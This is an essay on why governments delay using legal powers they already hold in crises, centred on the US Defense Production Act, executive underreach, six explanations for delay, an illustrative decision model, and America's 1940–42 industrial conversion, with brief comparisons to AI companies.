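# Why governments delay using legal powers they already have in technological crises, and what this suggests for AI

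## What it means for a government to hold back from a power it has

Governments often hold legal powers that fit a crisis but use them late, narrowly or not at all. On 18 March 2020, with masks and ventilators running short in the United States, President Donald Trump signed an order invoking the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president, among other things, make companies fill government orders ahead of everyone else's. The same day he wrote on Twitter that he had signed it for a "worst case scenario" and hoped there would be no need. Four days later a television interviewer asked Peter Gaynor, head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whether the president had ordered any company to make more of these supplies, and Gaynor replied, "No, we haven't yet."

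Governments have also held back from using their powers in wars and banking panics. Whether they will do so is now a practical question for artificial intelligence too, because they already have some powers over the companies that build the most capable models, and any emergency plan that relies on those powers assumes that officials will use them.

The exchange with Gaynor comes from *Has President Donald Trump invoked the Defense Production Act or not?* (Jacobson, 2020), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The article distinguishes invoking a power from using it, which people confuse in nearly every such episode. Invoking a power means formally declaring that a law applies, while using it means issuing an order under that law that binds someone. Trump had invoked the act. He had also delegated to the health department the authority to control how medical supplies moved through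 the civilian market, but as of 23 March the department had not used that authority.

Headlines can obscure the difference between invoking a law and using the powers it grants. In October 2026, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The memorandum authorized federal purchases and finance, but according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), it named no projects. On the day of signing, the government had invoked the law but had not yet bought or financed anything under that memorandum.

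### Executive underreach

Lawyers have written much more about leaders who take too much power in emergencies than about leaders who fail to use the power they have. Pozen and Scheppele (2020), in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, call the second problem executive underreach and define it as a "willful failure to address a significant public problem" that the executive has the legal and practical means to address, whether or not any law requires it to act. Each of the definition's four conditions rules out some cases of inaction.

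The problem has to be serious, and officials have to be able to see that it is. *Executive Underreach in the Response to COVID-19*, in Chicago Policy Review, quotes the essay's description of an underreacher who "sees a significant threat coming". A danger that officials had no reason to expect does not count, however bad it turns out to be. Most arguments about particular cases begin here, since people who agree that a disaster was terrible can still disagree about how clear the danger was beforehand.

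The executive must also have the legal power to act, but it need not have a legal duty to do so. This distinction matters in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Officials there are more likely to face court review for overstepping their powers than for not using them.

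Practical ability is a harder condition to apply. A government needs staff, money, information and practised procedures to make an order work, and all of those depend on earlier choices. Under a strict reading of the definition, a government that ran down its own agencies five years before the crisis did not hold back, because it was no longer equipped to act when the crisis came. Pozen and Scheppele recognise part of this difficulty. They argue that underreach can shrink the state's capacity and lower what voters expect of it, so that one failure to act makes the next more likely. But it is still hard to tell from their definition when the failure took place.

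Wilfulness is the hardest condition to prove. A leader who underreaches knows, or could easily learn, what might reduce the threat and has the power to start a plan, but refuses. A failed policy does not qualify, and Pozen and Scheppele want leaders to have some room to try things that may backfire. Proving wilfulness therefore requires evidence of officials' states of mind, such as what they had read, what options their staff presented, and what reasons they gave at the time. That evidence often emerges years later or never.

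Pozen and Scheppele acknowledge that the definition mixes description with judgment, as "overreach" does. Two historians could agree on every date and document in a case and still disagree about whether it was underreach. It is therefore safer to establish that a government delayed before asking whether the reason was ideology, fear of blame, pressure from business or something more creditable. Pozen and Scheppele had presidents and prime ministers in mind, but the four conditions also apply fairly well to a central bank or a bank supervisor, which can likewise choose not to use its statutory powers.

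### Cases that resemble underreach

Sometimes the government has no power to use. When Congress first passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, it let the president requisition property and fix wages and prices. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, so a president who declines to seize a factory under the DPA today is not holding back. The whole act expired on 20 October 1990, and Congress did not renew it until 17 August 1991, according to Neenan and Nicastro's 2023 study for the Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. That gap covered all the fighting of the Gulf War. Congress backdated the renewal to the day of expiry, but this could not help an official who had needed the power in January. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes a further lapse in October and November 2025.

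A government may also have a power on paper but no means of exercising it. In a recent example, President Trump gave the US Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and minerals, authority to place priority orders for energy. That power had long belonged to the Department of Energy alone. But the Defense Production Act requires every agency with such authority to issue rules on how it will work, and Interior had none. The department's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), due for publication on 4 December 2026, supplies them, mostly by copying the Energy Department's rules.

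A government may also decide, for good reasons, not to use a power it has. Pozen and Scheppele give the example of Sweden, which declined to impose a lockdown in 2020, and call it a "good faith outlier". Its health authorities took many preventive steps, some of them mandatory, justified them in a deliberative way, and worked within limits set by the Swedish constitution. On this account, Sweden is not at fault because it reasoned well at the time, even if the policy turned out to be wrong.

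The most awkward case is a government that threatens to use a power but doesn't use it. Gaynor told his interviewer that the DPA "really is leverage to demonstrate that we can use it". He said companies were already switching production, so nobody needed to force them. If he was right, the power was working without a single order. Governors and three national associations of doctors, hospitals and nurses thought voluntary production was too slow and asked for immediate orders. From outside, hard bargaining and bluffing look the same, because the government issues no order in either case. It helps to check whether the companies delivered what the crisis required in time, and whether officials had drafted the order they were threatening to sign, since a threat without a drafted order is close to inaction.

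### What the Defense Production Act contains

The DPA is the best example of an emergency power over industry, partly because American officials have used it in so many different crises. Congress modelled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 and passed it in September 1950, after the Korean War broke out. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Three of the Act's seven original parts, called titles, remain.

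Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president issue priority-rated orders, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets them. Rated orders are routine in the defence industry. The Defense Department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Allocation is a much stronger power, and it gave the act its reputation for "commandeering" industry.

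Title III lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, commitments to buy what they make, or equipment for their plants, all of which they can refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the main limits on this power: the president must normally make a formal determination first, and Congress must pass legislation before purchases and subsidies to fix any one shortfall can exceed $50 million.

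Section 705, in Title VII, lets the government survey an industry and subpoena records. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that in peacetime this power "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of business owners. Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements, which give competing firms some protection from antitrust law when they coordinate with one another and the government.

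A government that "uses the Defense Production Act" may be providing money, sending a questionnaire or issuing an order. Only rated orders, allocations and section 705 demands are compulsory powers, in the sense that a company faces a penalty for refusing.

### From statute to courtroom

An emergency power passes through several hands before it changes what a company does, and it can stall at each of them.

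A government can hold back from a statutory power only while the statute is in force. Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done 53 times by 2023. The latest renewal, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It was part of a stopgap spending law that took effect when the president signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). An agency planning a lengthy action in the first week of December 2026 has to account for the law expiring within days unless Congress acts again.

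The next step is a finding, a formal statement that the conditions for the power exist. For an ordinary rated order, the president need only deem the order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship in that market. Financing under Title III takes seven determinations by Baker's count, including that industry will not supply the capacity in reasonable time without help. These findings are short, but the president may hesitate for weeks to sign one because doing so publicly admits that the country is short of something it needs. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health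 emergency before any Title I order.

The president cannot place thousands of orders himself, so he then delegates the work by executive order to departments, which need rules and staff before they can do it. Baker counts five layers of law in a Title I order, from the Constitution down to an agency's internal regulations. The president cannot delegate the determinations for purchases and subsidies under Title III, so he has to make them while dealing with everything else in a crisis.

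An official can write an order only at this stage. The order has to name a company, a product, a quantity and a date, so somebody in the government must know what the company can make, how fast, and what it will stop making to comply. A badly aimed order can take material from a firm that was using it better.

If the company refuses, the government has to enforce the order. Federal courts can order compliance, and a wilful violation of the new Interior rules is a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Setting aside cases about foreign investment, Baker found surprisingly little litigation, and most of the leading decisions date from the 1950s. That probably means companies seldom fight. A government lawyer asked whether an unusual allocation order would survive in court therefore has little recent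 case law to go on, and may advise waiting even though no one has sued.

### Comparisons with AI

In war production, banking and medical supply, as in artificial intelligence, private firms run a system that is changing quickly, and they understand it better than the government does. A car maker knows which of its machines could cut aircraft parts. A bank knows, or ought to know, which of its loans are going bad, and a mask manufacturer knows which customers are waiting for orders. The officials who may have to command these firms get most of their information from them.

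AI fits this description well. Few people outside a leading AI company may have examined its newest model. Baker noted in 2021 that the Commerce Department bureau responsible for industry assessments had not published one on American AI since 1994, although section 705 gave the government the power to ask companies for information.

These precedents differ from AI in ways that limit the comparison. A shortage of masks is easy to see and count, whereas experts may disagree about what a worrying result from a laboratory test of an AI model means. Bank supervisors have long had a legal right to inspect banks' books. War usually brings more public agreement than a warning about software does. The precedents are therefore weaker evidence of how officials interpret an ambiguous danger than of how they deal with firms that know more than they do.

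### Measuring delay

Three dates are enough to measure a delay. One is the warning sign, an event or finding, short of catastrophe, that gives officials reason to expect serious harm. Another is the day on which a law that covers the problem is in force. The last is the first binding order. The executive's delay runs to that order from the warning or from the arrival of the power, whichever came later:

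executive delay = date of first binding order − the later of (date of warning, date the power became available)

If a warning came before the legal power to act on it, the legislature is responsible for the time between them, or whoever was slow to ask it for a law. The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, and the Defense Production Act became law on 8 September. President Truman could not have issued an order under the act during those eleven or so weeks, so none of that time counts as executive delay. By March 2020 the act had been in force for about seventy years, so the executive was responsible for the whole interval from warning to order. Time spent on findings, delegations and agency rules also counts as executive delay, because the executive controls them.

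The warning date is the weak point in measuring delay. Anyone who knows how a crisis ended can find an early memo that predicted it, and counting from that memo makes every government look slow. A range of start dates is better, from the first serious warning that reached a responsible official to the point at which the danger was public and hardly anyone disputed it. The order date can also mislead, because one token order ends the measured delay just as a thousand orders would, so the number of days has to be reported with how much the orders covered.

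The measure also leaves out cases where threatening to use the power was enough, and cases where a government had good reason not to act. A long delay is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, but it does not show that the government was at fault. The same three dates are needed for cases in which governments acted within days, so that the slow cases can be compared with them. If a government never issued an order, there is no third date, and the delay is best recorded as still continuing when the crisis ended.

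## Six explanations and what each one predicts

Suppose an official had the legal power to act and had been warned, but issued no order for two months. Six things could explain the delay. The official may have thought compulsion was wrong or useless. The firms concerned may have had too much influence. The official may have expected more blame for acting than for waiting. The government may have lacked the means to make an order work. Its lawyers may have expected to lose in court. Or waiting may have been the better policy.

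Few of these explanations were developed with emergency orders in mind. Some come from studies of company takeovers or defence contracts, so applying them to an unused emergency power means stretching them, some further than others.

### Ideology

Some officials object to compulsion on principle, because they think a government should not tell private owners what to make. George H. W. Bush made this kind of objection in 1992, when he complained that industry surveys were intrusive. Others object because they expect orders to backfire.

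A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books of Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) describes the outlook behind the practical objection. Liberal market societies, on this account, are deeply pessimistic about the human intellect. They assume that nobody has found the correct policy or is likely to, so governments should bargain and adjust, and constitutional barriers should limit the damage that powerful but fallible people can do. The market is attractive because it coordinates millions of people "without exposing them to authoritative commands from a single center". Lindblom, a Yale political scientist, was a well-known critic of corporate power, but he largely agreed about planning. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* reports that he thought central planners had too little knowledge, information and time for the enormous number of trade-offs they would face.

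An official who holds this view can refuse in good faith to issue an order during a shortage. He may expect an order for ventilators to take parts from another device that hospitals need just as much, and expect to learn of the mistake only after the damage is done. This worry is weaker where the government is itself the customer and knows exactly what it wants, as with the Pentagon's routine rated orders. Unlike someone who objects on principle, an official with these practical objections should therefore accept compulsion in such cases and change his mind when an order visibly works.

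Speeches about free enterprise are weak evidence for either kind of belief, since they are easy to make and suit almost any motive. Conduct in unrelated fields is better evidence. A president who really dislikes compelling firms should also be reluctant to do it in trade, energy and labour disputes.

Officials' attitudes to subsidy also help test whether ideology explains the delay. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider definition of national defence. A consistent believer in free markets should dislike subsidising a firm about as much as giving it orders. If officials refuse to command a firm but are happy to pay it, free-market ideology is probably not what is holding them back.

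### Business power

Lindblom explains that pattern by the power that private firms have in a market economy to decide where to invest, whom to hire and what technology to use. Those decisions largely determine jobs, prices and growth, and voters throw out governments that preside over a slump. Governments mostly cannot order firms to invest or hire, so they encourage them with tax breaks, subsidies, infrastructure or protection from competition. Officials therefore learn to ask what business needs before they decide anything. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business, and in a passage that Blokland quotes, he wrote that an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to grant it.

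Lindblom sharpened the point in a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises his argument that many reforms trigger their own punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy, without any business leader planning it. Farrelly's example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers would not need to conspire against it, because thousands of separate decisions to hire fewer people would hurt it just as badly.

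Priority-rated orders are a limited exception to Lindblom's rule that governments can only induce companies to act. An order can make a company ship goods it already knows how to make, but it is much harder to order a company to build a new plant quickly or put its best engineers on a problem. An official who will need those engineers' help next month has a reason not to antagonise the firm with an order today, even if the firm hasn't lobbied against one.

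That makes the theory powerful but hard to test. If officials defer to business before it lobbies them, there will be no record of lobbying, so failing to find one doesn't refute the theory. The theory also struggles to explain the many occasions when business loses. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Pepper Culpepper, 2015) notes that older scholarship had trouble reconciling those losses with the state's supposed dependence on capital.

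Firms depend on governments too. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, gives the example of the biggest banks in the American market, which make most of their money there and so depend on the "benign neglect" of American authorities. Firms depend even more on a government that is their only buyer. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a reply to Lindblom published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, argued that defence firms put up with close Pentagon control partly because many of them had nobody else to sell to. Officials have much less reason to hesitate when dealing with such firms.

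Culpepper's own theory, which sums up his research on corporate takeover rules, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, 2010). Salience means how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. When few voters follow an issue, managers win through what he calls quiet politics. *Quiet politics* (2011), an online essay about his book, quotes his list of what managers rely on, which is their strong capacity to lobby and the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* adds that governments often need that expertise to understand a complex technical matter.

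Culpepper and Lindblom predict different timing for the use of an emergency power. Culpepper's theory implies that officials will leave the power unused while only specialists are worried, then use it, perhaps abruptly, once the danger is widely reported in the news. Lindblom's implies that they will keep deferring to firms even after the public notices, especially when a weak economy makes it riskier to upset investors.

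Some evidence fits Culpepper's explanation. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But issues that unite the whole business community are usually visible ones, so the study is poor evidence about what happens when a single company asks a department for two more weeks.

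Business power also depends on whether firms stick together. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests after the 2008 financial crisis, once the government made clear that it would impose harsh structural reforms on them. Each bank then fought for its own interests. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while keeping its bargains with German carmakers. In a shortage, a government that finds one manufacturer willing to switch production has a similar advantage over those that refuse. So business power should delay orders most where very few firms have the capability, or where all the firms resist together.

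### Blame avoidance

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", meaning that they are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Political scientists have since tested this bias directly. Politicians who want above all to avoid blame keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass difficult decisions to others, and abandon positions that have become unpopular.

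Such a politician dreads issuing an emergency order. It immediately harms the company, the customers whose deliveries it delays, and the workers whose production line stops, and they all know it. Most of the people it protects never find out. If the danger fades, the order and the official who signed it look foolish.

Disasters are losses too, though, so voters with a negativity bias should also punish an official who let one happen. The bias therefore predicts delay only when the official can plausibly blame someone else, such as a predecessor, a state governor or a reckless bank. When there is nobody else to blame, the same motive should produce early and even excessive action. The clearest sign of blame avoidance is probably a long delay followed by a sudden flood of orders just as the press starts naming the person responsible.

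Christopher Hood (2011) groups techniques for avoiding blame into three types of strategy. Presentational strategies include winning the argument, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. Agency strategies allocate responsibility, for instance by delegating it. Policy strategies rely on the choice of policies and procedures. With emergency powers, invoking a law with great ceremony but issuing no orders under it could be a presentational strategy, and handing the power to a department could be an agency strategy. But large governments also delegate to get work done. Delegation would be suspicious if an official passed down the responsibility without the staff or money to meet it, and later denied having had it.

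Hood's *The Blame Game* also partly defends blaming, on the ground that it can help to pin down responsibility. If so, we should expect governments to act faster when one named person is responsible for a danger than when three agencies share responsibility.

Blame theorists have also tried to predict the timing of policy. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of how the US Congress handled asbestos, models when legislators claim credit, openly or quietly, and when they shift to avoiding blame, first partly and then fully. In the model, what the public believes depends partly on how hard legislators make it to get information and partly on events outside their control. The asbestos record fits the model, but it is a single case about a legislature and a hazard that took decades to become a scandal, so it offers only loose guidance on a crisis that unfolds in weeks.

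### Weak state capacity

Sometimes officials hold back because they know that an order would not work. Lindblom had suggested that the government could control ordinary companies the way the Pentagon controls its contractors, by guaranteeing their profits in return. McNaugher replied that this was possible but expensive. Each military service keeps a large staff of officers and civilians to track a contractor's costs and decisions. Engineers write and rewrite the specifications, and other offices check compliance with the regulations. McNaugher called the result a "parallel hierarchy" to the companies' own management. He argued that to make decisions for business, the government would have to duplicate much of what business does.

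Assembling the staff needed to use a law like the Defense Production Act (DPA) takes more than two weeks. This helps explain why using the DPA can be routine at the Defense Department and daunting at a department that has seldom placed a rated order. The second department may not know which factories could make the product, and it may have no lawyer who has drafted an order and nobody to inspect the goods. An official there who declines to sign an order that would mostly create confusion may be making a sound judgment.

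If this explanation is right, orders will fail when governments do issue them. They will go to the wrong company, ask for a quantity that no one can make, or be delayed by a missing form. Under the same leader, agencies with experienced staff should act sooner than agencies without them.

Capacity is an awkward final explanation for two reasons. First, it results from earlier decisions. An agency may be unable to act in a crisis because a legislature suspicious of government cut its staff five years before, or because companies objected to filling in questionnaires. Weak capacity can then be the immediate cause of a delay whose deeper cause is ideology or business power. Second, capable governments also hold back. McNaugher notes that from at least 1971 the Defense Department's announced policy was to keep oversight of its contractors to a minimum, hoping to encourage creativity and efficiency,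 although it had the authority and the people to do more.

### Legal doubt

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do so. American lawyers have since cited the case as a warning to presidents who act boldly in an emergency.

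*Youngstown* is a narrower warning than its reputation suggests. Truman claimed authority from his office and the Constitution to seize the steel mills. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025) describes the seizure as a use of the Defense Production Act, but Truman's order did not rest on that act. The government told the Court that the act's procedure for taking property was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Truman also chose not to use the Taft-Hartley Act, a labour law under which he could have asked a court to postpone the strike for eighty days. So *Youngstown* concerns a president who passed over the powers Congress had given him and claimed one it had not. The case should worry officials who want to improvise, but it is a poor excuse for not using a statute that fits.

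The newer doubt affects officials who do have a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency taking a step of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it, and a broad phrase in an old law may not be enough. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Ward, who heads a Pentagon office responsible for the defence industry, writes that the Court has used this reasoning to strike down a moratorium on evictions, a workplace rule requiring vaccination or testing for COVID-19, greenhouse gas regulation and the cancellation of student debt. The debt plan would have cost an estimated $469 billion to $519 billion, which the Court noted was ten times the figure in the eviction case. One could infer a threshold of about $50 billion, though Ward admits that this is a major oversimplification. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the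 Court ruled that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Ward argues that the risk of a lawsuit can cause delay whatever the courts finally decide. He imagines a tense moment in 2027, when the president uses the DPA to make the big arms manufacturers put new weapons ahead of older ones and of foreign sales. The companies fear losing their foreign customers and sue. The cases survive the first motions to dismiss, and years of litigation hold up mobilisation. The DPA's "necessary or appropriate" standard is the kind of broad wording the Court has lately distrusted. The worry is greater when officials apply the act to a new industry such as AI. Ward proposes a remedy that would take little effort. The Pentagon would tell Congress in advance what it expects to order, and Congress would amend any wording that is too vague.

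There are reasons to discount the fear. Ward himself cites the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who expects the end of deference to make "ripples" rather than "waves" in foreign relations, where judges have other grounds for listening to the executive. An unlawful order can also achieve a lot before a court stops it. Truman held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks. In August 2021 President Joe Biden said publicly that a new eviction moratorium would probably fail in court, but his administration reissued it anyway because the litigation would at least give tenants some time. It gave them about three weeks. Officials who cite legal doubt as their reason for not acting therefore have to explain why it stopped them when it did not stop Biden.

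Timing also limits this explanation. *Youngstown*, decided in 1952, cannot explain hesitation in 1940, and a doctrine that took shape in 2021 and 2022 cannot explain hesitation in March 2020. Officials in those years may have had other legal worries, but if those worries delayed a decision, there should be legal memoranda written before it. Legal reasons given afterwards are weaker evidence, because lawyers can produce one for almost anything.

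### Reasoned restraint

The case for waiting has three parts, and a fair account of any delay has to consider them before it turns to motives.

Waiting can bring information. Early reports of a danger are often wrong, and an order that commits factories to the wrong product is costly to undo. If next week's evidence will probably settle the matter and the delay does little harm, a careful official waits. The harm varies widely between crises. Pozen and Scheppele's essay on underreach cites a preliminary estimate that 54 per cent of reported American COVID-19 deaths up to 3 May 2020 would not have happened if distancing and other controls had begun a week earlier. A week's delay in responding to a slow industrial shortage would do far less harm.

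Voluntary cooperation can also be faster than compulsion. A willing firm will tell the government what its machines can do without being asked, which a firm under orders may not. A voluntary contract doesn't require the government to find that something is scarce, and it gives the company less reason to sue. Ward points out that the voluntary measures behind Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, produced little litigation. But voluntary cooperation works when the firm wants the business. McNaugher recalls that when the Atomic Energy Commission offered companies assured profits to build experimental nuclear plants, a few accepted, without much enthusiasm, because they could make plenty of money elsewhere.

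The third part concerns abuse. Governments tend to keep emergency powers. Pozen and Scheppele cite the legal scholar Oren Gross, who sees a "strong probability" that emergency measures will eventually seep into the ordinary legal system. They also cite Scheppele's own study of dozens of states of emergency, which found a common script that damages constitutional government. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Orbán's government rule by decree with no fixed end date. Grabow complains of a milder American case, in which the DPA, a law for wartime production, became a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". But Pozen and Scheppele also cite a survey of responses to COVID-19 in which 58 per cent of countries relied on legislation and only 36 per cent declared a state of emergency. In many of these countries, legislatures and courts kept working as checks.

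The argument that a power could be abused is strongest for open-ended powers and weak for a single order that covers a named product and expires in ninety days. It also doesn't explain why officials would fail to prepare. Officials with good reasons to wait can say what fact would change their minds, have someone collecting it, and have a draft order ready. Without those, "we were waiting for more information" is hard to distinguish from indecision.

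### A small decision model

A little arithmetic shows how these pressures work on one official. The model is only an illustration. None of the theorists above proposed it, and the numbers are invented. The official acts when

p·q·L > C + (1 − p)·F

Here p is the chance that the crisis is real. L is the political loss to the official if it strikes, and q is the share of that loss that acting would avert. C is the certain cost of acting, such as a quarrel with an industry. F is the blame for a false alarm, which comes only if the crisis turns out not to be real, with chance 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold above which the official acts:

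p* = (C + F) / (q·L + F)

With L = 100, q = 0.5, C = 10 and F = 20, the threshold is 30/70, so the official acts once they think the probability of the crisis is at least about 43%. Changing any one of these numbers moves the threshold.

The last column gives the delay each threshold implies compared with the baseline, assuming that each week's news doubles the odds that the crisis is real. The odds are the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it is not.

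| Change to the baseline | Threshold p* | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | – |
| No blame for a false alarm (F = 0) | 0.20 | about 11 days earlier |
| Business or ideological resistance (C = 20) | 0.57 | about 6 days later |
| Others take part of the blame (L = 60) | 0.60 | 1 week later |
| A 40 per cent chance that a court blocks the order (q = 0.3) | 0.60 | 1 week later |
| Weak capacity (q = 0.2) | 0.75 | 2 weeks later |

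Buck-passing and legal doubt give the same threshold because only the product q·L enters the formula. A historian therefore could not tell them apart from the date of the order alone.

The pressures also compound. With weak capacity and resistance together (q = 0.2 and C = 20), the threshold reaches 1, so only certainty would be enough. If the official can also pass on some of the blame (L = 60), the threshold rises to 1.25. Since no probability exceeds 1, the official never acts, even when certain that the crisis is real. This is true whenever C is larger than q·L, however many warnings the official receives.

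The model leaves out a great deal, including the option to wait, because it covers only one choice at one moment. Suppose p is 0.5 and the other numbers are at the baseline. Acting now is worth 25 − 10 − 10 = 5 to the official. If one more week would reveal for certain whether the crisis was real, and the delay cut q only from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 15. The official should then wait, even though p is already above the threshold. Acting now is better if the delay pushes q below 0.2, or if the week reveals nothing new.

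L also counts only the official's own loss, and the public's may be many times larger. If L is set to 500 to represent the public's loss, the threshold falls to 0.11. Much of what critics call underreach could happen when p is between 0.11 and 0.43, where acting would serve the public but waiting suits the official. Real officials can also take half-measures, such as drafting an order or sending a questionnaire. They worry about precedent, and they may get their estimate of p from the firms they would have to command. The formula fits objections on principle worst, because someone who thinks compulsion is wrong may not be weighing costs at all.

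### Telling the explanations apart

The timing of an order cannot by itself show why a government delayed. Several explanations can be true of one delay, and some make overlapping predictions. For example, business power and blame avoidance both predict action once the public is alarmed. The most useful evidence is therefore what one explanation predicts and the others do not, preferably found in documents that people wrote before they knew how the crisis would end. Quick decisions can also weaken an explanation. If a government with few staff and nervous lawyers acted within three days, weak capacity and legal doubt become less convincing as reasons why another government took three months.

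| Explanation | What we should observe if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | The same leader avoids compulsion in unrelated fields and dislikes subsidies too. Policy shifts soon after a change of leader. | The leader compels firms freely elsewhere, or pays firms that he refuses to order. |
| Business power | Officials drop or soften orders after consulting the firms, or in anticipation of their objections. Money takes the place of orders. Delay is longest where a few firms hold the capability or all resist together. | Officials order powerful, united firms to act before the public is paying attention, or delay even when the firms ask for orders. |
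| Blame avoidance | Announcements come without orders. Responsibility moves down without staff or money. Action comes suddenly when critics name the official. | Officials act early although a false alarm would clearly be their fault and others would share the blame for a disaster. |
| Weak capacity | Orders fail when issued. Practised agencies move faster than unpractised ones under the same leader. | The first orders work promptly with the staff already in place. |
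| Legal doubt | Written legal advice dates from before the event. Officials ask Congress for clearer powers. Novel uses wait while routine ones go ahead. | Legal reasons appear only afterwards, or the same government takes bigger legal risks elsewhere. |
| Reasoned restraint | Records name the fact that officials are waiting for. They collect it, draft orders meanwhile, and act when it arrives. | The fact arrives and nothing happens, or nobody was collecting it. |

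## Converting American industry for war, 1940–1942

American rearmament before and just after Pearl Harbor is probably the best-documented case of a government being slow to use compulsory powers it had over industry. From May 1940, when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, until December 1941, the United States was at peace but arming itself and Britain, while its factories also served a civilian boom. After the war the government published the minutes of the agencies that ran the programme, beginning with the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946). Official historians also wrote long studies from the files. We can therefore compare what officials were told in the spring of 1941 with what they did that summer. The record has a slant, because the official historians worked for the government they were describing.

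### The laws before Pearl Harbor

Congress passed three important laws, and the Defense Production Act later adopted much of their content. The first, enacted on 28 June 1940, let the president give Army and Navy orders priority over private and export orders.

Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the peacetime draft law of 16 September 1940, went further by letting the president order a firm to supply anything it normally made or could make, at a reasonable price. The firm had to fill that order before all others. If the owner refused, he committed a felony and the government could seize his plant.

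A law of 31 May 1941 extended priority to subcontractors, to countries such as Britain whose defence the president thought vital, and to other orders that served defence, such as housing near arms plants. It also let him allocate scarce materials among civilian users. According to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the Budget Bureau's official history, officials had been unsure whether they could legally decide, for example, if aluminium should go into juke boxes or cooking utensils, and the law removed that doubt.

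Ten days after section 9 became law, the president made it harder to use. In *Letter on Taking Over Plants Refusing Government Orders for Defense Materials*, Roosevelt (1940) told the Secretary of War to send every proposed compulsory order to the president's civilian advisory commission first. The secretary had to explain why the order was necessary, show that the firm could make the product, and justify the price. The commission would then seek a solution through "the voluntary cooperation of industry". The secretary could issue the order only if that failed and the commission agreed.

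All three laws were passed after the German offensive of 10 May 1940, which is a reasonable date for the warning. The executive's delay in using each law is therefore measured from the date of that law rather than from the warning.

| Power and date | First substantial use | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for military orders, 28 June 1940 | Order M-1 on aluminium, 22 March 1941 | nearly 9 months |
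| Seizure of plants, 16 September 1940 | North American Aviation, 9 June 1941 | nearly 9 months |
| Allocation of materials among civilian users, 31 May 1941 | Compulsory cut in car output, August 1941 | under 3 months |
| The same power | Ban on sales of new cars, 1 January 1942 | 7 months |

The Army and Navy had a priority ratings system from June 1940, but it is not in the table because commercial manufacturers took part voluntarily.

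### From advisers to a War Production Board

Roosevelt's first agency had almost no power of its own. In May 1940 he revived the National Defense Advisory Commission (NDAC), which a 1916 law already provided for. He told reporters that a new law would take "weeks and months and a great deal of pro and con discussion". He had already rejected the Army and Navy's Industrial Mobilization Plan, which would have put one administrator in charge of the wartime economy. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of the car industry's conversion written for a defence research institute, explains that Roosevelt did not want to hand over that much control or suffer the political damage of doing so in peacetime.

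William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, advised the commission on production, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader, advised it on employment. Roosevelt did not delegate the priorities power to the commission until 21 October 1940, almost four months after Congress had granted the power, and the armed services continued to run most of the system. The commission could have imposed compulsory controls on how private firms distributed materials, but Wanek, citing the historian Paul Koistinen, reports that it never did.

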